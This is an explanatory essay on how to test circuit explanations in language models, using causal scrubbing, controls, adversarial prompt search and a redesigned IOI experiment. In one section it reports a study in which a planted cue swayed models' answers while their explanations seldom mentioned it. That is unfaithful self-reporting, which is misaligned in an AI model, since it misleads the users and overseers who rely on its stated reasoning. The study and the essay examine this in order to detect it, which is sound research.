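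Known accounts of a circuit can fail badly when tested. For example, the usual description of induction heads recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the description so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens and use information from several more routes. They made these changes to improve the score, so the 86% isn't independent evidence for the revised description.

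Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed causal scrubbing, later commented that his team got "mediocre results for IOI" with it, and that findings like these helped persuade them to stop working on interpretability. He suspects that others haven't adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had supported published accounts of small networks that do modular arithmetic, so it doesn't reject everything.

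Redwood Research doesn't claim that the test catches every false hypothesis. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because both allow the same swaps. So on the IOI templates, neither the test nor patching could distinguish "the name that occurs once" from "the name that differs from the last one mentioned".

A hypothesis can also score better because it leaves something out. If it ignores the negative name movers, the test replaces these heads' activations with activations from random inputs. The model may then perform better than usual, which can hide damage that the hypothesis causes elsewhere.

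### A wrong hypothesis that causal scrubbing accepts

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial networks, using hypotheses known to be true or false as controls. In one experiment, the network adds four digits in a fixed order. The correct hypothesis scored a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random answers. Another 23 hypotheses had the digits in a different order. Swapping the two digits that the network adds first did not change the loss, which is correct because their sum is the same. Other changes raised the loss, and hypotheses with more wrong steps did worse, as they should in a good test.

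A different network shows how the test can fail. It receives a list of numbers. The last is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The right answer is the sum of the list, but the network always outputs the sum plus 2, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number.

According to this hypothesis, the last number is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from a random list. There are four equally likely cases:

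| Real last number | Replacement | Network's error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

In the second row, the replacement lowers the total by 2 and the network then adds 2, so the output happens to be right. In the third row, the two errors add up to 4. The average error is $(2 + 0 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2$, which equals the network's normal error. The false hypothesis therefore scores 100%, even though the network uses the last number every time. Random answers would give an average error of 6, so the network isn't guessing.

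Checking each input separately would expose the problem, because the error changes in half of the cases. Squaring the errors before averaging would also expose it, because the normal average would be 4 and the scrubbed average would be $(4 + 0 + 16 + 4)/4 = 6$. *Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at individual inputs and being wary of models that do the task poorly, because a model that makes errors can improve on some inputs while it gets worse on others. Averaging the logit difference over prompts can hide a circuit's errors in the same way.

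Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two procedures that give the same results on every input in the dataset, even though they could behave quite differently on other inputs. If the hypothesis is that part of a network sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting method that part uses. A researcher with an obvious method in mind may still feel that a high score confirms it.

These networks are artificial, and *Practical Pitfalls* makes no claim about how often such failures occur in trained models. The examples show only that the false-pass rate isn't 0.

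### False interpretations that pass after every control fails

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines whether a test that rejects every false control can be trusted when it accepts a claim. Its experiments cover simplified models of physical systems, maps between the internal representations of neural networks, and features of language models. None of them involves a circuit, so the paper's reasoning applies to circuit studies but its numbers don't.

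The study separates a descriptive test, which checks a property that a candidate should have, from a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the interpretation is right. One descriptive test for a simplified physical model is whether it can predict its own future. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, because its future is always zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems while retaining no information about them. A second test, which checks whether the simplified model preserves chosen measurements of the real system, rejected it every time.

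The team checked the two tests together on artificial systems with known answers. Together, the tests accepted all 24 correct simplifications and none of the 72 false ones, whereas the first test alone had accepted 47 of the false ones. When the team estimated the simplification from data instead of using the known answer, only 17 of 24 passed.

The experiments on maps between networks had a similar result. A common similarity measure compares two networks' representations without using the proposed map, so randomly rotating the map doesn't change the score. In four comparisons of Pythia models, an acceptance rule that relied partly on this measure accepted 12 of 20 false maps. The team then changed the activity in one network, used the map to transfer the change to the other, and checked whether it had the same effect on the second network's output. This test rejected all 20 false maps and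 accepted the correct one in all four comparisons.

The results for sparse autoencoder features are the most relevant to circuit labels. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If it is active unusually often before a certain word, they infer that it helps the model predict that word. The descriptive test required a feature to be active before the word more than four times as often as the word's overall frequency would suggest. It rejected all 16 false controls, which included random directions, scrambled features and features that were almost never active.

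The team then removed, one at a time, the 150 features with the strongest associations from each of four model layers. A feature passed this consequence test if removing it damaged predictions of its word significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% passed. The team ran the same test on control features that were about as active but belonged to other words, and only 0.5% passed.

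These features passed far more often than the controls, so the associations are informative. But more than half of the labels lacked support from the consequence test, even though the descriptive test had rejected every false control. The controls were too easy, because none of them was a feature with a strong association and a wrong interpretation, which is the error a reader should worry about. Random circuits have the same shortcoming as controls for an account of IOI, because rejecting them is little evidence that a test would reject a circuit with the right heads and the wrong labels.

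Some of the features that failed may still have had the right label, because the consequence test can miss real effects. The team measured how often it does so using known-true controls, which are directions in the model's activity that should directly affect a given word. In the two layers from Pythia-410M, the controls often had the wrong effect, so the test isn't validated there. In the two from Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the controls and supported 40% of the labelled features. If it detects correctly labelled features as well as it detects the controls, and passes no incorrectly labelled ones, about $0.40/0.90$, or 44%, of the labels are correct. Correctly labelled features may well be harder to detect than the artificial controls, in which case the share is higher.

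The answer also depends on which consequence the researcher checks. When the team switched features on where they are normally inactive, instead of removing them, 65% of the features had the expected effect on their word. 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

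## Designing tests that a false claim would probably fail

To design a test that a false claim would probably fail, a researcher starts with a rival hypothesis that someone could reasonably hold. A random circuit is not such a rival. Before running the model, the researcher finds a prompt or an intervention for which the claim and the rival predict different results. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads when they made the name signal and the position signal conflict. Five designs of this kind rule out different rivals.

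| Design | Rival it can exclude | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out templates | The circuit depends on a feature that the search templates happen to share | Each new template is a fresh test only once |
| Matched negatives | The components act whether or not the task calls for them | It is hard to remove the trigger and nothing else |
| Search for the worst prompts | The circuit matches the model on average but not prompt by prompt | The search finds failures without explaining them |
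| Predicted mistakes | Another procedure gives the same right answers | The model has to make enough mistakes |
| Predictions from weights | The label fits only the prompts that suggested it | Weights show what a component does with idealised inputs |

### Held-out templates

A held-out template is one that was not used to find or describe the circuit. It can rule out a rival explanation only if it lacks the feature that explanation relies on. Suppose a researcher searches for the IOI circuit on ten of the 15 templates and tests it on the other five. All five still introduce two people joined by "and", so the test would not distinguish a mechanism that needs such a pair from one that works with any two names.

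In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues divide the IOI templates and the words that fill them into four groups with no overlap, and they keep a private test set. This prevents a discovery method from scoring well just because someone tuned it to particular wordings, as a benchmark for comparing methods should. It is a weaker test of whether a circuit would still work on a different kind of sentence.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues changed more than the wording of the prompts. They found the same components at work even on prompts that name the recipient twice, which the published procedure can't handle. They note that earlier checks outside a circuit's original format were often limited. For example, researchers had tried the greater-than circuit and an arithmetic circuit on altered prompts, but their comparisons were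 mostly qualitative.

New sentences don't help much if the contrast prompt can't distinguish the rival explanations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses six variants of IOI, including one in the passive and one with filler text. In all six, the contrast prompt replaces the second mention of the giver with a random name. In the standard sentences, this both removes the repetition and changes the last name before the blank, so a head that marks the repeated name and a head that marks the last name would both respond.

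### Prompts on which the mechanism should do nothing

A matched negative resembles an ordinary prompt but lacks the condition that should trigger the mechanism. For IOI, one could be "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought a". The names and the repetition are unchanged, but the next word should now describe a thing, not a person. If name mover 9.9 raises the logit of "Mary" as much here as it does when the prompt ends in "gave a drink to", then it promotes the unrepeated name whether or not an indirect object should come next, and "identifies the indirect object" overstates what it does.

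*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) includes matched negatives in a set of "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks that a program must pass. A proposed mechanism should survive rewording that leaves the task unchanged, fail on matched negatives, do little damage to other behaviour, and outperform simple alternatives that intervene on the same scale. The paper also recommends plotting the effect on the task against the damage elsewhere, at several strengths of intervention. In a case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, the tests exposed interventions that reacted to particular words or mishandled negation. Measuring only the effect on the target behaviour had not revealed these faults. The pilot was too small to show how often published circuits have them.

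Other tasks can serve as negative controls for a whole circuit. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples of one task but not specific to it, because circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons are specific to a task but vary too much between its examples. A circuit made of whole components may therefore pass every test on its own task even if little about it is specific to that task.

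A test that uses matched negatives also has to include prompts where the component should act. Otherwise, a head that does nothing on any prompt would pass every matched negative.

### Searching for the worst prompts

An average can hide a minority of prompts on which the circuit and the model behave quite differently. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts using the published IOI, greater-than and Docstring circuits. They drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 contrast prompts for each task and tried all one million pairs. For each pair, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the contrast prompt and computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

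| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly predicts "Tiffany". When the contrast prompt was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, the circuit's top prediction was "them", and a divergence of 14.64 means it gave "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million. Components outside the circuit apparently carried this prediction over from the contrast prompt, where Daniel gives a drink to two other people and "them" would be a sensible continuation.

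uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that kisses and necklaces often appear among the worst cases, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit wake up in romantic contexts. They report further evidence for this in an appendix. The ten worst pairs they print support it only weakly, since they contain just six different sentences, three with a romantic object and three with a basketball. Another pattern fits all ten. The recipient always has a name usually given to women, while the giver and everyone in the contrast prompt have names usually given to men. Either pattern could be an accident of looking only at extremes. To find out, someone could write new prompts that vary the object and the gender of the names independently.

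A search for the worst cases can refute the claim that a circuit matches the model on every prompt of a certain kind, and it suggests where to look for missing parts.

The size of a circuit's worst error means little without something to compare it with, because every circuit does worst on some prompt. The greater-than circuit did worst when the model had to name a year after 1694 and the contrast prompt had a year ending in 01. Few endings are allowed after 94 and nearly all are allowed after 01, so a large divergence was predictable. In each of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer still matched the model's.

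The search also covers only what the researcher samples. If $n$ prompts are independent, the probability that all of them fall below the true 99th percentile is $0.99^n$. Bringing this below 5% takes 299 prompts, and the worst of them is then probably an upper bound for the 99th percentile. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a tighter bound that needs 1,049. Their million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 contrasts, so they count the pairs as only 1,000 samples for this purpose. The bound also does not cover words outside the list. Their prompts used eight objects, and the same eight appear in the templates of *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026).

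### Predicting the model's mistakes

Two procedures that give the same right answers may still go wrong on different prompts. Wang and colleagues used this idea when they predicted that repeating both names would cause more errors. But many explanations could predict a higher error rate, including the simple one that extra names make any prompt harder. Predicting *which* prompts the model gets wrong would exclude more rival explanations.

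Suppose the model makes 100 errors on 400 prompts with both names repeated. Before looking at the answers, a researcher marks the 100 prompts on which the S-inhibition heads attend most to the second mention of the recipient. If her account had nothing to do with the errors, the model would get about 25 of the marked prompts wrong, with a standard deviation of about 4. Finding 60 errors among them would therefore strongly support her account.

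She should still compare her predictions with those of a simple rule, such as marking the 100 longest prompts. If this rule identifies 55 of the errors, her account of the heads has added only five. The design also needs a model that makes errors fairly often. On the original templates, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 0.7% of the time, so 400 prompts would yield about three errors.

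### Predictions read from the weights

A component's weights are the same on every prompt, so a label derived from them makes predictions far beyond a templated dataset. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small this way. In the IOI circuit, this head is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the correct name. They claim that this is one case of a general behavior. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers would predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely.

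Two properties of the weights should hold if this is right:

- When the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit in particular. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most.
- When the model is about to predict a token, the head should attend to earlier copies of it. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the matching token attracted the most attention.

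The second result has another possible explanation. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so the head might simply attend to anything that resembles its input. The team therefore repeated the calculation with the current token in place of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which is evidence against this explanation.

They then moved to OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output moved, using the KL divergence $D$. For comparison, they also removed the head's whole direct effect on the output by mean ablation. The share of the effect explained is

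$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{nothing kept}}}$$

which is 1 if copy suppression accounts for everything the head contributes directly. The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% on the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

This is a much more severe test than any experiment on IOI templates, because a label that held only for names in sentences about giving would have explained little of the head's effect on web text. The test is lenient in one respect, because the stripped-down head could still use the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict, or ten tokens in a 200-token passage. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely when the head acts or how strongly, and that their calculation from the weights simplifies the head's real inputs.

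Their result also changes the interpretation of the IOI circuit. The label "negative name mover" correctly describes what head 10.7 does on the templates, but it suggests that the head specializes in names. The wider test showed that the head suppresses many kinds of repeated words. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Since copy suppression helps a model compensate for missing heads, dropout can't be the whole reason that GPT-2 small compensates for them.

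### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

All five designs become weak tests if the researcher can choose the criterion after seeing the result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) fixed the criteria in advance and reported claims that failed them. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether a language model that explains its answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a certain option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue.

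Eftekharizadeh used three common methods to look for traces of the cue inside the explanation, and all three initially gave encouraging results. For example, copying activity from the answering stage into the explanation stage moved the output by 0.194 on the study's scale, but copying activity from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activity from elsewhere, regardless of what it represented.

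The main test edited the model along a direction from which the option named by the cue could be read. The claim would pass only if the edit had a clear effect and a control direction reproduced less than half of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit easily beat random directions with similar geometry. But a second control, fitted by the same procedure with the cue labels scrambled, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed. It would have passed if the random directions had been the only control.

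Eftekharizadeh also tested the effects on fresh data, using part of the questions to build each method, part to settle the remaining choices, and the rest for a single final analysis. In Llama-3.2-1B, one effect was clearly positive on the questions used for choosing but vanished on the final set. Another effect in the same model met the criterion, but an additional check showed that the real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled control edit and twelve times as large as the random one. Eftekharizadeh still counted the effect as a pass and reported the imbalance beside it, which is better than changing the criterion after seeing the result.

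### How common such tests are

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten papers for tests of the assumptions that link an experiment to a causal claim. One such assumption is that patching a head doesn't activate some parallel route. They found no paper with a test that could have falsified such an assumption. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis, and the other seven had none.

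The sample is small, the choice of papers was deliberate, and a single person coded them. The verdict on Wang and colleagues also seems harsh. Lin and Liu give them no credit for the prompts that repeat both names or for setting two signals against each other, although either experiment could have produced evidence against their account. Lin and Liu also write that the team patched 10 heads, when the circuit has 26. They fault the team for not engaging with a criticism that other researchers published a year later. A larger audit of 30 papers found no section on assumptions in any of them, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have found one in the body of a paper.

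In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way of checking its experiments. They recommend testing on data from outside the original distribution, sampling at random instead of choosing examples, comparing results with null baselines, and reporting negative cases. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them hard to compare. They also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

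Together, the two papers make it plausible that such tests are uncommon. They don't support a percentage for the field.

### Redesigning the IOI test

The following redesign tests one link in the IOI circuit. The sentences are new, and all of its numbers are illustrative.

The claim is that the four S-inhibition heads mark the name that occurs twice, which makes the model prefer the other name. One rival explanation, the last-name rival, is that the heads mark whichever name comes last before the blank. Another, the pair rival, is that they mark one member of a pair joined by "and", so they would mark nothing in a sentence without such a pair.

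Each contrast prompt changes a single name in the original prompt. The researcher takes the four heads' outputs at the final token of a contrast prompt and patches them into the original run. The score is the resulting fall in the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".

| Form | Prompt | Change in the contrast prompt | Claim | Last-name rival | Pair rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Last "John" becomes "Mary" | Falls | Falls | Falls |
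| Giver last | "John met Mary at the store, so John gave a drink to" | Last "John" becomes "Mary" | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Recipient last | "John was early. John saw Mary arrive, then gave a drink to" | First "John" becomes "Mary" | Falls | No change | No change |

The standard sentences can't separate the three hypotheses, but the recipient-last sentences separate the claim from both rivals. In the example, the repeated name is John in the original and Mary in the contrast, but Mary comes last in both. Heads that mark the repeated name would turn the model away from Mary after the patch, while heads that mark the last name would send the same signal as before.

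#### Splitting the templates

For a new circuit, the researcher would write all her templates and set some aside at random for the test before searching. Here she can't test on the 15 published templates, because Wang and colleagues used them to find the heads. She asks her own colleagues to write 60 new templates, 20 of each form, and doesn't look at them until the plan is final. She also keeps separate lists of names and objects for the test.

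#### Score and threshold

She draws 50 pairs of names for each template and averages the fall in the logit difference. A template counts as a hit if the average fall is at least 1. She counts templates rather than prompts because prompts from the same template aren't separate chances for the claim to fail. A form passes if at least 16 of its 20 templates are hits.

If the patch had no systematic effect, a template's average would be as likely to rise as to fall. The chance of a hit would then be at most 1/2, and with independent templates,

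$$P(\text{16 or more hits}) \le \frac{4845 + 1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.006$$

If the claim is true and gives hits on 90% of templates, it passes the 20-template test for a form with probability 0.96. Requiring nine hits on ten templates would be worse, because the true claim would then pass with probability only 0.74. A weaker mechanism that gives hits on 70% of templates would pass the 20-template test with probability 0.24, so the test's severity against that mechanism is only 0.76.

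#### Controls

Before intervening on any attention heads, the researcher checks that the model gives the recipient's name a higher probability than the other name on each template. If it doesn't, the template can't be used to study how the model identifies the recipient, so she replaces it with a spare and reports the replacement.

She then runs a sham patch, using the heads' outputs from a prompt that keeps the same names in the same places but changes one other word, such as "early" to "late". The sham patch shouldn't lower the logit difference. As known-false controls, she runs the whole test on 59 random sets of four other heads from layers 7 and 8.

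#### What each outcome would mean

| Standard | Giver last | Recipient last | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The claim survives, and neither rival alone explains the result |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The last-name rival fits better |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The pair rival fits better, unless the model uses other heads here |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | None of the three hypotheses predicted this |
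| Fail | Any | Any | The experiment doesn't reproduce the known effect, so the other results have no clear meaning |

Heads that signalled both the first name and the last name could still pass on all three forms, because the repeated name also comes first in every recipient-last sentence. Ruling out this rival explanation would require longer sentences with a third person at both ends. The test also doesn't cover the duplicate token heads that supposedly supply the signal, or sentences in which no name repeats.

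The main test needs about 9,000 short runs of a small model, and the random controls add about 177,000. Writing 60 natural sentences whose tokens line up would probably take longer than doing the runs.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose the heads pass on the standard sentences but fail on both new forms. The pair rival predicted this, yet the result doesn't establish that the pair rival is true. A hypothesis $H$ predicts an observation $O$ only with the help of other assumptions $A_1$ and $A_2$:

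$$(H \land A_1 \land A_2) \Rightarrow O$$

If $O$ doesn't occur, at least one of the three is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who described it for experiments in physics, and W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general. Here $A_1$ is the assumption that the model uses the same heads in the new sentences, and $A_2$ is the assumption that the patch changes only what the researcher means to change.

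In practice, further experiments can help distinguish the three explanations of the failure because they predict different results, although some philosophers conclude that a determined believer can always save a hypothesis.

| Further test on the new sentences | The label is wrong | The model uses another route | The patch is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham patch | Harmless | Harmless | Does damage |
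| Remove the four heads from the full model | Preference for the recipient falls | Preference holds | Hard to interpret |
| Search again on half of the sentences and test on the rest | The same heads matter, in a different role | Other heads matter | The result changes with the type of ablation |

The sham patch should come first, because a faulty patch makes the other results unreliable. In an early experiment, Eftekharizadeh deleted the cue, which shortened the prompt and shifted all the later tokens out of alignment. The experiment produced an effect of the expected size, but the effect disappeared after this error was corrected.

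Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also reran their search with a second kind of ablation, in which the contrast prompts kept the original place and object. The mean divergence for the IOI circuit dropped from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of the average failure came from mixing in other places and objects. That mixing doesn't explain every failure, because the worst case was still about 15 standard deviations above the new mean, and the circuit sometimes named the giver, or a person from the contrast prompt, with high confidence.

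Whether the larger figure is a fair measure of the circuit depends on the claim being tested. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher version of the test because nothing in the published account of the mechanism depends on the place or the object. This is a good argument against the claim that the circuit is sufficient, but a weaker one against the claim that the heads choose between two names, because the components that carried the unwanted information may have nothing to do with that choice.

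To find out whether the model takes another route, the researcher should check whether the old circuit works on the new sentences and the new circuit on the old ones. Finding a different set of connections isn't enough, because different-looking circuits can do the same job. If the model's preference survives the removal of the four heads, other heads may have been producing it all along or may have started to compensate only after the removal. Measuring each head's contribution before the removal distinguishes these cases. Tracing circuits prompt by prompt, as Franco and colleagues do, would also show whether the new sentences form a group of their own. Wu and colleagues suggest that closer agreement between circuits from different templates justifies more confidence in the effect of an intervention.

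If GPT-2 small used different heads to complete "John met Mary at the store, so John gave a drink to", that would refute the claim that it identifies indirect objects with this circuit wherever the task arises, but not the narrower claim that it does so on the 15 templates.

Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as showing only that a claim is "not established", since the model might use the cue in a way nobody tested. That rule suits a claim that *some* connection exists, but it is too lenient for a claim about all sentences of a certain kind, because a clear counterexample with a working patch is enough to refute that claim.

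#### Narrowing a claim and rescuing it

If the claim fails a test, the researcher may narrow it to say that the heads mark the repeated name only in sentences with a pair joined by "and". The narrower claim gives up predictions that the old one made, and she should say so. The evidence from the standard templates still supports the narrower claim.

A researcher can rescue the old claim by blaming something else for the failed prediction. She might say that the new sentences aren't cases of indirect object identification, or that the patch must have failed there. Such an excuse is sometimes correct, but it is ad hoc unless she tests it separately. The sham patch tests the second excuse.

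A narrowed claim can also be wrong, because the researcher draws the new boundary after seeing which sentences failed. The claim may hold "only with a pair", or only when both names appear before the first verb. The old results fit both boundaries. The sentence "At the store were John and Mary, so John gave a drink to" can help separate them, because it has a pair but both names come after the first verb. If the heads' signal still follows the repeated name in new sentences like this one, the "only with a pair" boundary has passed a test that it could have failed. "At the store, John met Sam and Mary, so John gave a drink to Mary and" also has a pair after the verb, but it would be a poor test because it repeats both John and Mary.
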